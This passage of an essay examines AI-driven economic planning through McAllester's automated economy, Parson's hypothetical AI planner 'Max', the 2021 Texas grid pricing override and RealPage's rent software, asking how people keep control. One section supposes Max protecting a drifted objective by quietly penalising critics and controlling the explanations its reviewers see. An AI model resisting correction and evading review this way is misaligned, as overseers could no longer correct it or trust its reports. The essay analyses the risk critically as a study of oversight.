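McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, applies Kantorovich's result to an economy in which people consume but do no work and manage nothing. The objective is to maximise the value of what they consume at market prices, so each purchase acts as a vote on what to make. Goods that consumers don't buy directly, such as the engines that go into cars, get shadow prices instead. McAllester shows that a plan satisfies a standard optimality condition exactly when every production process in use breaks even at these prices and no unused process would make a profit. In the factory example, a third good that sold for 35 and needed three machine-hours and one unit of steel would cost 40 to make, so neither a planner nor a profit-seeking firm would make it.

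A single planner and a crowd of competing AI agents could therefore arrive at the same allocation, though the result doesn't show that either would. The condition covers only small changes, so a plan can meet it and still be far from the best plan. Market prices also move as output changes, so the system would have to keep measuring them. McAllester leaves open whether an automated economy that pursued this objective could become misaligned as it evolved.

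He also sets aside how money is distributed, though he notes that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. Distribution seems central to human control. People in this economy earn no wages, so apart from anything they own, they can influence production only by spending the income someone grants them. If that income shrank, the economy would still efficiently serve whoever had money to spend.

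McAllester's planner starts with the production data, which Hayek said a planner could not have. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection in two ways, by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and by letting one decision-maker process much more of it. AI systems can read old records, learn skilled workers' tacit habits from transcripts and other traces of their work, and find patterns that no person could. Staff at Walmart's headquarters may now know better than a local shopkeeper which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream, though the shopkeeper once knew this better than any distant executive.

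Their model is about whether a chain's headquarters or its local managers should own the cafés. If a manager can't pass on what she knows about her neighbourhood, she should own the café. Ownership gives her more reason to learn what her customers like, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with the chain. Once her knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and coordinate all the branches.

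How much coordination has to be worth depends on how much headquarters can process. Let *g* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and *s* the share of the uncoordinated return that she could get without headquarters. If there are *n* similar cafés and headquarters can process information about *k* of them, central ownership is better whenever

*g* > (*n*/*k*) × (1 + *s*(*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1)).

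Take 100 cafés and let *s* be 0.2. If headquarters can handle 50 cafés, coordination has to multiply returns by about 2.4 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets it handle all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. (Central ownership can sometimes be better below these thresholds too.)

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's best example is the cookie chain Mrs. Fields, which in the 1980s used a rule-based program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". They also point out that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This fits their theory but is weak evidence for it, because industries also become concentrated for other reasons, such as mergers.

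In this model, control stays with humans but passes from many people to a few. But if headquarters can handle 100 cafés only because an AI system processes the information, the executives resemble Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, with formal authority over decisions they cannot assess. The managers who might have spotted a mistake no longer have a say. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect centralisation to weaken people's incentives to invest in skills, so the managers may also stop learning enough to spot mistakes.

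### Why planners may still fail

In a June 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that AI would not make central planning work. Hayek was concerned with adaptation to change, which requires creating new information as well as using existing information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that people still do better in rare situations with little data and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times, but they expect the human advantage to shrink as AI improves.

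They are probably right about the trend, but it doesn't refute Acemoglu's point. No amount of data reveals the demand for a product that nobody has thought of. Someone has to make it and see whether it sells. An AI system could do that too, but it would be taking a risk as an entrepreneur does, rather than calculating from known data as Lange's computer would.

Acemoglu also worries about power. He argues that Stalin had enough information to allocate grain properly in the early 1930s, when a famine killed five million Ukrainians, but used it to extract as much grain as possible. Better computation would not have helped, because the problem was Stalin's objective.

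An AI planner would also depend on data from people who may have reason to distort it. Maltsev recalls that Soviet planners set a firm's profit as a percentage of its costs, so the more it spent, the more it earned. A manager who can get extra steel by exaggerating his needs has as much reason to exaggerate to an AI planner as to a human one. Sensors and cross-checks would catch some of these lies, but probably not those consistent with the rest of the data.

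A simulation from June 2026 seems to show that a planner can overcome these difficulties. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a conventional planning program with two simulated markets in invented economies of 150 sectors. The score combined eleven kinds of failure, including unmet essential needs, inequality and environmental damage, so lower was better. The planner averaged 0.10 over ten economies, while the markets averaged 0.27 and 0.31. The planner also had the lowest score in all 100 further economies that Fernández Salguero generated as a check.

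Fernández Salguero then explains why the result does not show that planning is better. The simulation favoured the planner in several ways:

- The planner used the full table of which sectors supply which. The firms did not, and never had to buy inputs from one another.
- In a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm assigned to them at all, and no firm could move in.
- The planner had a rule for meeting essential needs first, which the score rewarded. The markets had no equivalent, such as emergency reserves.
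- The code fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever it did.
- The planner received hidden local information and estimated demand to within about 3%.
- Most of the economies in the final test were of types that the earlier runs had already used.

The fifth advantage alone prevents the simulation from answering Hayek, because it gives the planner knowledge that Hayek said a planner could not get. The result about computing speed is more solid. The program solved the linear equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. A real economy has millions of products, and its plan would need constant revision, but Fernández Salguero's conclusion that computation is no longer the main obstacle seems right. Lange was right that a computer could do the arithmetic, but the hard problems are those he left to people.

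### If full planning fails

People could lose control of allocation piece by piece even if Hayek and Acemoglu are right and no system, including "Max", Parson's design for an AI planner, ever plans a whole economy well. This is because the objections to a single planner apply much less to a system that runs part of one business.

Mises noticed that state-owned enterprises in 1920 managed to calculate well, and he attributed this to the private economy around them, which gave them prices to use and methods to copy. An AI system that orders stock for a supermarket has the same advantage. It can look up what everything costs, and the supermarket's profits show roughly how well the system is doing, so nobody has to gather the whole economy's knowledge in one place.

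Hayek's argument also gives less reason than it may seem to expect that people will keep making economic decisions. He showed that decisions should lie with whoever knows the local circumstances, and in 1945 that had to be a person. An AI agent with access to a shop's cameras, order book and customer messages could now be the "man on the spot". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that even an economy run entirely by AI would leave some decisions to local systems, if only because signals take time to travel. McAllester's automated economy could consist of competing agents. Either economy could be as decentralised as Hayek wanted with no people making decisions about production.

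Piecemeal adoption is also less likely to meet the resistance that stopped OGAS. The finance minister could see what he would lose if a national network were built. When a supermarket automates its ordering, a few buyers lose authority, and buyers at other supermarkets have no reason to object until their own employers do the same.

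## "Max": a design for an AI that runs the economy

Even if a computer could plan an economy, someone would still have to set its goals and make sure it pursued them. Lange and Hayek said much less about this than about whether planning was possible. Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, went further in *Max* (2020) by designing an AI called Max that runs the economy of a democratic state. He presents it as a thought experiment and finishes unsure whether Max would be good for people.

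### What Parson assumes

Parson gives Max unlimited computing power, which lets him skip the old argument about whether computers are fast enough, but he does not assume unlimited data. He calls data the weakest link in the design, because collecting it can be costly and intrusive, and some of it has to come from people who may lie. He thought the claim that sensors and good incentives could capture workers' tacit knowledge was contestable. The claim looks more plausible now, for the reasons Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give.

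Parson also assumes that Max stays under human control, but adds in a footnote that this is true only as far as anyone controls something so complex. Otherwise Max's world is fairly familiar. Goods are still scarce, so they have prices, and people choose what to buy with limited money. Far fewer people work, but firms still exist and need staff. Max's job is to improve on the market where it fails, mainly by dealing with monopolies and externalities (costs or benefits that fall on outsiders, as with pollution).

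### Quantities, prices or taxes

Parson's simplest design, Quantity Max, is an old-fashioned central planner. A furniture factory might receive timber, glue and ten workers, with orders to make 500 chairs by Friday. Even assuming that all these quantities fit together perfectly, Parson rejects the design because the factory's human manager can make flimsy chairs, sell some of the timber, bully her staff or dump waste in the river, as long as Max cannot see it. More detailed orders would give her fewer opportunities to cheat, but they would also remove the reason for having a human manager.

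Samothrakis (2024) agrees in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, despite favouring a limited form of computer planning. If a planner orders 100 loaves, the bakery has a strong incentive to cut corners, and stricter rules lead to subtler cheating and more bureaucracy. Parson's second objection is that commanding production would violate people's liberty, especially if Max assigned them to jobs.

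Price Max sets the price of everything, including wages, and lets firms decide what to make. Managers keep enough of the profit to motivate them to find cheaper timber or design better chairs. (Lange's planner would have taxed away the whole surplus.) But Max has to work out millions of prices that a market would have produced anyway, which requires information about every firm's methods and every customer's tastes. The state also has to suppress black markets.

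Parson prefers Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and Max adds a tax or subsidy to correct for effects the market price leaves out. Most of the data Max needs therefore comes from the market.

Suppose fertiliser costs 40 a ton to make and competing firms sell it at that price. Farmers buy 60 tons at 40, and one ton less each time the price rises by 1. Each ton also does 20 of damage to a fishery downstream, so its full cost is 60. Max adds a tax of 20 a ton.

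| | Market alone | With Max's tax |
|---|---|---|
| Firms receive per ton | 40 | 40 |
| Farmers pay per ton | 40 | 60 |
| Tons sold | 60 | 40 |
| Damage to the fishery | 1,200 | 800 |
| Tax collected | 0 | 800 |

The 20 tons that farmers stop buying were worth 50 each to them on average but cost 60 with the damage included, so society gains 200. Max would instead subsidize things that benefit outsiders, such as health care or research.

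The right adjustment is sometimes harder to recognise. If a single firm made all the fertiliser, it would earn most by selling only 30 tons at 70 a ton, but the ideal amount, even allowing for the pollution, is 40 tons. To get the firm to sell 40, Max would have to pay it a *subsidy* of 20 a ton, and could then recover the monopoly profit with a fixed charge. Someone who saw only that Max was subsidising a polluter could not tell whether the system was working properly or was corrupt.

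### The free-market reply

Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke attacked Max and two other planning proposals, including Samothrakis's, in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2025. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) quoted their main argument, that prices arise only when people compete for scarce goods, so a computer cannot simply collect them. This is a good objection to Price Max, but it mostly doesn't apply to Pigovian Max, which lets people trade first. It does apply to the part that Max adds, because nobody buys and sells damage to the fishery, so someone has to estimate it.

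The full article, which Human Progress republished, also argues that entrepreneurs who face opaque rules may invest less or leave, and that people will change their behaviour to avoid the system. Such avoidance is a bigger problem for Parson's preferred design, because he assumes that market prices stay informative even when everyone knows Max will adjust them, though he admits that people might game the system. For example, a firm that expected to lose its monopoly profit could hide it by overpaying a supplier it also owned. Max would then have to estimate some prices from scratch, as Price Max does.

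### Four numbers for voters

If Max only corrected externalities, monopolies and gaps in people's information, it might not need a full definition of social welfare. A more ambitious Max, such as one that favoured the poor, would need an objective function. Parson would have each person's AI assistant learn what is good for that person by watching and asking questions, then pass on the information Max needs. Max would then add up everyone's welfare using four numbers chosen by voters or their representatives.

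| Parameter | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| Aversion to inequality | Gains to worse-off people count for more |
| Discount rate | Future gains and losses count for less |
| Aversion to risk | Possible bad outcomes count for more |
| Weight of non-economic goods | A clean environment counts for more relative to consumption |

Damage of 1,000 a century from now counts as about 370 today at a discount rate of 1% a year, but only about 8 at 5%, so a single vote on the rate could nearly remove the distant future from the calculation. Parson expects the weight given to non-economic goods to be the main control on the total size of the economy. He suggests that legislators could set these numbers by statute, parties could campaign on them, or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could decide them.

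He concedes in a footnote that this is "a stark constriction of the space of democratic control of the economy". The state would keep its other regulatory powers, so people could still campaign to ban a pesticide. But someone who thought Max's tax on fertiliser was too low could not raise it by voting on any of the four numbers without also changing prices everywhere else.

### Capturing Max

Many technical and opaque steps lie between the four numbers and the price of a ton of fertiliser. Parson thinks the biggest risk is that somebody captures the objective function. Anyone who could bias Max's decisions even slightly would have unprecedented power to get rich or reshape society, and Max's apparent neutrality might hide what they were doing. Max would be the most valuable target for influence in the economy, even though one of its main jobs is to stop firms from profiting through influence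 instead of production.

The danger is greatest if Max sets a separate adjustment for each transaction. The advantages are that Max could charge poor buyers less and tax a sale without preventing it. If a buyer would pay up to 90 for a bicycle and the seller would accept 40, Max could take 30 and still leave both better off. But Parson warns that a state could begin by taxing firms that make their workers miserable, go on to tax grumpy people or unpopular religions, and end up paying people to obey the authorities. Individual prices would also make abuse hard to spot, since a customer could learn nothing by comparing her price with her neighbour's.

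Restricting politicians to four broad numbers gives some protection, because they cannot use any of the four to favour a particular company. For the steps below those numbers, Parson recommends as much transparency as possible, explanations of decisions, independent review, and correction or compensation for people Max has wrongly harmed.

These remedies would work best for large physical harms. Max could explain that it taxed fertiliser because of the fishery, biologists could sample the river, and a court could order a refund if the true damage was only 10 a ton. Parson thinks that relatively few goods, such as fossil fuels and toxic chemicals, may account for most of the harm, so reviewers might be able to check the adjustments that matter most. They would find it much harder to check whether Max was right to raise the price of one man's third drink because he would regret drinking it.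 Compensation also depends on victims noticing the error, and people probably won't notice if they pay a penny too much on every purchase.

### Do four numbers amount to control?

Legislators could test Max by changing a number and watching what happened. If they raised the number for aversion to inequality and poor people's prices did not fall, they would know something was wrong.

The test would miss a bias that stayed the same when the numbers changed. Suppose the fertiliser industry persuades an engineer to record the damage as 15 a ton instead of 20. The tax falls to 15, farmers buy 45 tons, and the fishery suffers 900 of damage instead of 800. Max still responds correctly whenever legislators change one of the four numbers, and the industry keeps its advantage. A proof that the plan was optimal would not reveal the bias either, because it would use the false figure. The engineer would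 have effective control over this part of the economy, even though the legislators had formal authority over all of it.

So people have real but coarse control through four numbers, but only if somebody independently checks the data and the steps in between. This is a reason to prefer a modest Max that publishes a few hundred taxes and subsidies, even though a more ambitious one might do more good.

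How a system treats inequality can also change unintentionally. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 language models hand out tasks to 12 smaller models of differing ability, and treated each task as a benefit to its recipient, like paid work. It scored fairness from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that every recipient got the same number of tasks. The 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, compared with 0.82 for handing out tasks at random, because they mostly favoured the recipients who produced most.

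More worrying for Parson's design, the balance shifted when the researchers made a seemingly unrelated change. Limiting DeepSeek-V3, one of the fairer models, to one-sentence answers cut its fairness score from 0.59 to 0.45, and an operator might impose such a limit just to save money. Threatening the models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average, so whoever wrote the instructions could also shift the result. The experiment used 2025 models and measured their default preferences, not whether they could follow a number set by a legislature. It still suggests that legislators could not rely on the value they had enacted and would need to keep testing Max's behavior.

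### If people are not in control

Parson's remedies assume that Max will accept correction. If Max had instead learned an objective slightly different from the one legislators chose, and acted to protect it, it could use individual prices against anyone who tried to change that objective, much as Asimov's Machines ruined their opponents' careers. A critic's company might pay a little more for everything, for reasons that no reviewer could check. Max would also learn what people wanted through their AI assistants, and those assistants could influence what people wanted. Explanation and review would offer little protection if Max wrote the explanations and was the reviewers' only source of data.

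People could also lose control of a Max that never resisted them, if switching it off were too disruptive. The disruption would depend heavily on the design. Without Quantity Max, deliveries would stop. Without Price Max, firms would have to set prices with no recent practice. Without Pigovian Max, the price of fertiliser would fall from 60 to 40 and the extra pollution would return, but farmers could still buy fertiliser. Parson chose Pigovian Max for its efficiency and its respect for liberty, and it is also the easiest to override. That advantage would probably shrink over the years, as clinics came to depend on Max's subsidies and firms built factories to suit its taxes.

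Parson's case against Quantity Max rests mainly on the behaviour of human managers, so full automation would weaken it. He notes that AI managers separate from Max might have interests of their own. But in an economy like McAllester's, where no people work or manage anything, a planner could run the factories directly. Command planning would then lose its main practical flaw, and no human managers would be left to take over.

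### Three routes to Max

A country could adopt Max by political decision, perhaps switching over on a public holiday, when there is little business. Parson thinks this is unlikely without a severe economic crisis. Voters would want proof that Max worked, which would take years of publicly approved testing. Firms that profit from pollution or monopoly would oppose even the tests.

Small groups could try Max first, such as a religious community, or a country like Norway whose government already owns a large share of many companies. They would have trouble with outside trade. If Max charged 60 for fertiliser that cost 40 elsewhere, members would buy it there unless Max also taxed imports. Parson also suggests a narrower system, Capital Max, which would steer investment and compete with private funds.

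The route closest to present trends begins with private companies, whose planning systems would grow until a few firms controlled much of the economy. A government would then take over the systems and give them a public purpose. Parson warns that this would be a revolutionary change and might be violent. It might also fail technically, because companies build their systems to predict what people will buy, not to measure well-being or damage to a river.

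This route requires people to lose a good deal of control before they try to take it back, and they might never try. Parson fears that companies or states with powerful AI could use it to gain still more power, causing either upheaval or a slow loss of "human welfare, agency, and hope". He therefore recommends that governments invest early and heavily in AI designed for public purposes, instead of assuming they can convert commercial systems later.

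## Texas 2021: officials overrule an electricity pricing algorithm

Max is hypothetical, but a computer program already does part of its job for the Texas power grid by deciding which power plants run and setting the price of their electricity. During a winter storm in February 2021, the program produced prices that state officials thought were far too low, and they overruled it within a day. The program is conventional optimisation software, not AI. People wrote its rules, and it doesn't learn from data. The officials had the advantages that someone overruling an opaque system would lack, but their override still resulted in an expensive mistake.

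### How the program sets a price

ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, runs the grid that meets about 90% of the state's electricity demand. Plant owners send it offers stating how much electricity they will produce and at what price. Every five minutes, the dispatch program selects the cheapest offers that meet demand within the limits of the power lines (ERCOT, 2025). In 2021 it coordinated more than 710 generating units and 46,500 miles of lines, according to the *2021 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2022) by Potomac Economics, the state's independent market monitor.

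Suppose a small grid has three plants.

| Plant | Can produce | Asks per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 400 MW | $0 |
| Gas plant | 500 MW | $30 |
| Oil-fired plant | 300 MW | $150 |

If demand is 800 MW, the program takes all the wind power and 400 MW from the gas plant. One more megawatt-hour would cost $30, so every plant receives $30 per megawatt-hour, including the wind farm, which bid $0. This $30 is electricity's shadow price. If demand rises to 1,000 MW, the oil-fired plant has to supply the last 100 MW, and every plant receives $150.

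Prices also vary by place. If the line from the wind farm could carry only 200 MW, a town using 800 MW would need the oil-fired plant again and would pay $150, while the spare wind power at the farm's end of the line would be worth nothing. A plant on the town's side of such a bottleneck could charge almost any price. According to ERCOT's training course *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), the program therefore runs twice each time, and the second run caps the offers of plants in that position.

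If demand reaches 1,300 MW, the three plants are 100 MW short and no offer can set the price. The Texas rules of 2021 called for a price of $9,000 per megawatt-hour in a shortage, an estimate of what customers would pay to avoid losing power. Texas pays generators for the electricity they deliver, not for keeping plants available, so rare high prices have to help pay for spare plants. High prices also give owners a strong reason to get frozen plants running again.

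### A shortage that the formula missed

In the early hours of 15 February, plants were failing in the cold as demand soared, and ERCOT ordered companies to cut power to customers. At the height of the storm, more than 52,000 MW of generating capacity was offline. The grid normally runs at 60 hertz and can operate at 59.4 hertz for up to nine minutes. That morning it spent just over four minutes at or below that level. A total collapse could have left Texas without power for weeks or months, according to *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (Hecht, 2024), the Texas Supreme Court's later ruling on the episode.

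While millions of people had no power, the price should have been $9,000, but it fell as low as about $1,200. The small grid shows how this can happen. Suppose demand is 1,300 MW and the operator cuts off customers who use 200 MW. The remaining demand is 1,100 MW, so the oil-fired plant has 100 MW to spare and the price is $150, as if there were no shortage. A blackout of 500 MW would lower the price to $30.

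The real formula was more complicated, but ERCOT thought it had failed in a similar way. ERCOT was holding some power in reserve to keep the grid stable, and the formula counted those reserves as evidence that the shortage was over. The state's utility commission later blamed a computer glitch, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021), but the software was correctly following faulty pricing rules. Potomac Economics gives the more convincing explanation that these rules accounted for several kinds of emergency action but not for blackouts.

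### How officials changed the price

The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which oversees ERCOT, held an emergency meeting that evening and ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the blackouts, reasoning that scarcity is greatest when customers are losing power. The commission's *Second Order Directing ERCOT to Take Action* (2021), issued the next day, repeats the instruction and gives its legal basis. State law gives the commission "complete authority" over ERCOT, and ERCOT determines prices unless the commission directs otherwise.

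In a notice to the market that night, ERCOT (2021) explained that its staff were entering the size of the blackouts, in megawatts, into an existing field in the software. This meant they did not have to switch off or rewrite the program. The field feeds a second calculation of what the price would have been without emergency measures. On the small grid, adding back the missing 200 MW brings demand to 1,300 MW again, which is more than the plants can supply, so the price goes to the cap. The change took effect at 22:15, according to an update from ERCOT (2021). It altered only the price, and the program still chose which plants to run.

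The commission had first told ERCOT to raise the prices for earlier hours as well, but it withdrew that instruction on 16 February. S&P Global (2021) quotes Commissioner Arthur D'Andrea as saying the commission should not reprice if doing so would harm people "through no fault of their own".

The commission also suspended a rule meant to protect consumers. Once prices had been high enough for long enough in a year, the rule was supposed to lower the price cap from $9,000 to $2,000 or 50 times the price of natural gas, whichever was greater. Gas usually cost about $3 per unit, but it went above $400 during the storm, so the rule could have raised the cap to $20,000. Officials noticed this in time and kept the cap at $9,000.

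### The price stays at $9,000

ERCOT lifted the last blackout order at 23:55 on 17 February but kept the price at $9,000 until 9:00 on 19 February, another 33 hours. London Economics International's *Analysis of ERCOT market prices during February 2021 winter storm event* (2021) shows that the number staff were entering roughly followed the size of the blackouts until 20:45 on 17 February. It then stayed at 20,000 MW, even after the blackouts had ended.

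The consultants also recalculated what prices would have been without the commission's orders.

| February 2021 | Average actual price | Estimated price without the orders |
|---|---|---|
| 15th, from 22:15 | $9,000 | $5,168 |
| 16th | $9,000 | $4,194 |
| 17th | $9,000 | $2,614 |
| 18th | $9,000 | $758 |
| 19th, until 9:00 | $8,840 | $965 |

The override therefore raised prices most on 18 February, when the blackouts were over. Vistra, a power company whose subsidiary Luminant was challenging the orders in court, paid for the study, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the consultants tested their method against actual prices from before the override, and the market monitor also found that ERCOT had surplus generation offered at well below $9,000 during the extra hours.

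The monitor estimated that ERCOT had overpriced electricity by $16 billion. This is the best-known figure from the episode, but it is not what customers lost. Many suppliers owned power plants or had bought electricity in advance at an agreed price, so they did not pay $9,000 for most of what they used. In a letter of 11 March, Potomac Economics (2021) calculated how much money would change hands between companies if the commission corrected the prices:

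| Correction | Net effect |
|---|---|
| Energy bought and sold during the extra hours | $3.2 billion |
| Payments to generators for energy they did not produce | $1 billion |
| Reserve prices above $9,000 | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $5.1 billion |

The $1 billion was a side effect of overriding the price but not the program's choice of plants. At $9,000, every power company wanted to produce as much as it could, but the program still matched output to real demand and limited many plants to less. The market's rules compensated their owners for the lost profit. On the small grid, the oil-fired plant might be running at 100 MW out of 300. If someone forced the price up to $9,000, the plant's owner would be owed $8,850 for each of the 200 megawatt-hours it did not produce every hour, even though nobody needed that electricity.

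The $0.9 billion had a different cause. Software for the day-ahead market had priced some reserves at more than $25,000 because its settings put the penalty for a reserve shortage above the price cap for energy.

### Was it a mistake?

ERCOT's managers said they had kept the price up on purpose. In a presentation to legislators, ERCOT (2021) argued that plants had been returning to service and then failing again, and that forecasts for the next two mornings showed more demand than the available plants could meet. In *Brazos Bankruptcy Trial*, Curriden (2022) reports that Bill Magness, then ERCOT's chief executive, later testified that the price was a decision to "protect the reliability of the system" and not an error. KUT (2022) reports that he also said the commission's chair, DeAnn Walker, had told him to do whatever was necessary to keep the outages from returning.

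The fear was reasonable three days after the grid had come within minutes of collapse. But the commission's written order covered only blackouts in progress, and ERCOT had promised in its first notice that the number in the field would match those blackouts. ERCOT also had a cheaper way to keep plants available. It can instruct a plant to run for reliability and guarantee that its costs are covered, and the monitor said it would accept such payments for the 33 hours. The monitor's criticism seems right, because raising the price of every megawatt-hour in the market was a very expensive way to keep some plants on standby.

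On 4 March, the monitor asked the commission to correct the prices, and the commissioners declined the next day, according to Utility Dive. Reversing the override was already harder than making it had been, because companies had settled other contracts based on the $9,000 price. ERCOT also had no fund of its own, so every refund would have had to come from another company. Nobody used the market's price-correction procedure to undo the officials' mistake, although ERCOT used it to correct a software error from the same week. ERCOT's *Potential Price Correction* (2021) disclosed that the error affected 15 February, and its *Board-Approved Price Correction* (2021) announced that the board had ordered new prices and new bills, two months after the error.

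Brazos Electric, a cooperative, filed for bankruptcy after receiving a $1.9 billion bill. Companies failed to pay more than $3 billion they owed ERCOT. All three of the state's utility commissioners resigned.

### The court's ruling

Luminant, which said it had lost a net $1 billion buying electricity at $9,000, argued that the commission had no right to set prices. An appeals court agreed in 2023, because Texas law says that competition should determine the price of electricity. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision on 14 June 2024. Chief Justice Hecht pointed out that the same law requires a reliable grid and asks for competitive methods only "to the greatest extent feasible". Competition could therefore give way in an emergency, and the commission was responsible for deciding when.

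The court refused to judge whether the orders had been necessary, or whether the high prices or the blackouts had saved the grid. It also did not rule on the extra 33 hours. The decision therefore confirms the commission's formal authority to override the program, but provides no evidence that the commission used that authority well.

After the storm, the commission lowered the price cap to $5,000, starting in January 2022, and removed the link between the low cap and gas prices. A 2023 law lets the commission give ERCOT spoken instructions in an emergency, but requires the commission to define in advance what counts as an emergency.

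### Why the override worked, and why it cost so much

The fault was easy to see because a falling price during a blackout makes no sense. If the formula had been wrong by 5% on an ordinary day, the commission would probably not have met that evening. ERCOT's staff also knew the rules well enough to identify what the formula had left out and which field they could use to add it. Even outsiders could follow the calculation, as the consultants did using only published rules and data. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the commission had formal authority and also knew enough to use it.

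It helped that people could correct one input and leave the rest of the program running. Switching the program off would have been far more dangerous than leaving the price wrong, because nobody could have chosen the output of 710 generating units by hand every five minutes.

The ease of the override also made the mistake expensive, because one number entered in one field changed the price of electricity across most of Texas and stayed in effect until someone removed it. If the override had expired after a few hours unless renewed, officials would have had to decide again once the blackouts ended. They might still have extended it, since Magness said he would do the same again, but they would have had to justify each extension.

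### Manual control now, and what AI would change

On 5 December 2025 ERCOT introduced a new version of the system, which chooses energy and reserves together every five minutes and takes better account of how much charge batteries hold (ERCOT, 2025). The program now calls on some reserves automatically, but operators must still instruct plants that are switched off to start. They had to do this on the second day, when wind and solar output fell below the forecast. ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Update* (2025) records that 1,415 MW of these reserves ran for an hour and a half. People can still intervene by hand, but they cannot review each decision before it takes effect. A separate control program adjusts plants every four seconds to keep the frequency steady.

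How AI affected this control would depend on which tasks it took over. An AI system that only forecast demand would be fairly easy to supervise, because operators could compare each forecast with actual demand the next day. If AI agents wrote the offers for power plants and batteries, the dispatch program would be as transparent as it is now, but the reasons behind the offers would be harder to see. ERCOT could see that a battery's owner was asking $1,500 and could enforce the cap, without knowing whether the agent was responding to a real shortage or had learned that holding back power raised the price.

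Replacing the dispatch program with a neural network would weaken human control the most. Engineers could still check that a proposed plan met demand without overloading a line. If they kept the conventional program running, they could also compare the costs of the two programs' plans. But if the network priced electricity at $1,200 during a blackout, they might not find a field to correct. They could override the network and impose a price of $9,000, as the commission did, but it would be harder to tell when to stop without knowing what had gone wrong.

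## RealPage: how hard it is to reject a recommended rent

The Texas commission could overrule its pricing program in one evening because it had authority over the whole market, whereas a landlord that uses software to set rents has authority only over its own buildings. The landlord can reject the software's recommendation any day, but American prosecutors accused RealPage, the largest maker of such software, of deliberately making rejection tedious. RealPage estimates that it has at least 80% of the market for such software. Landlords have used its two main products, YieldStar and the newer AI Revenue Management (AIRM), to price about 3 million apartments.

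The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the products worked. It includes an amended version of the complaint the department first filed with several states in August 2024. The account presents the prosecutors' side, and RealPage settled before the claims were tested at trial. But much of it quotes RealPage's own documents and landlords' testimony.

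### From rivals' leases to a recommended rent

Landlords who used AIRM or YieldStar sent RealPage private data every night, including the rent each tenant actually paid after discounts, the length of each lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. RealPage collected more through its other products, such as a program for managing leasing. Together, these products gave it confidential data on over 16 million apartments, more than five times as many as it priced.

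AIRM is AI in a modest sense, because it uses machine learning to make predictions but does not act on its own like an AI agent. It relies on three models, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the later settlement. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment. The other two predict how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a new rent and one after. RealPage trained these models on millions of leases and applications from many landlords. YieldStar had no such training stage, but it also used rivals' private data to recommend rents.

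The software made a recommendation every night for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building:

1. It compared the building with similar ones nearby and worked out the range of rents their tenants were really paying.
2. It forecast how many apartments would become vacant and how many leases the building should have signed by then.
3. It proposed a change if leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast, or if rivals' rents had moved.
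4. It estimated how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent, and used this to decide how big the change should be.

The software's design favoured rent increases. It could recommend a rent above the top of the local range, but never one below the bottom. It also raised the recommended rent for any lease ending when many other apartments were due to become vacant, but never lowered it for one ending when few were.

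That last adjustment came after the manager had chosen a rent for the floor plan. If the landlord used a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, the adjustment also depended on when rivals' leases would end. A manager could therefore reject every recommendation and still charge rents that partly reflected rivals' private data.

### One click to accept

By 9:30 each morning, the property manager had to accept the recommended rent for each floor plan, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. She could accept all the recommendations at once, but she had to give a specific business reason for each one she rejected, even if she only kept the previous day's rent. RealPage told managers that preferring another price was not enough. The reason had to be based on information unavailable to the model, such as renovation work in the building.

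Her explanations went to a pricing adviser, who usually worked for RealPage. Some landlords used their own staff as advisers after RealPage had trained and certified them. If the adviser disagreed with her, the dispute went to her regional manager. One customer complained that the design made it hard to do anything except accept the recommended rent.

Automatic acceptance removed the need to decide each morning whether to accept the recommended rent. By default, the software applied any change of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. If it recommended the largest increase allowed every week, a rent of $2,000 would reach about $2,720 in four weeks without anyone approving it. Landlords could change these limits or switch the feature off.

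RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to switch on automatic acceptance with limits of 0%, so that the feature would accept nothing. The adviser later had only to ask for wider limits, so RealPage could get customers to hand over control in small steps. An internal training document described the aim as building enough trust that customers would let the feature run with "very wide parameters".

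### What acceptance rates can show

Landlords do not have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025). The best evidence that they often didn't is in the complaint. RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the manager's final rent for the floor plan is within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords accepted an average of 40–50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The Department of Justice argues that this rate understates the software's influence and gives figures for looser definitions.

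| Final rent compared with the recommendation | Share of floor plan rents |
|---|---|
| Within 1% | 40–50% |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | More than 85% |

RealPage's definition can miss a lot of influence. Suppose a manager thinks $1,950 is the right rent, sees a recommendation of $2,100 and settles on $2,050. RealPage would record a rejection, but the recommendation would still have raised the rent by $100.

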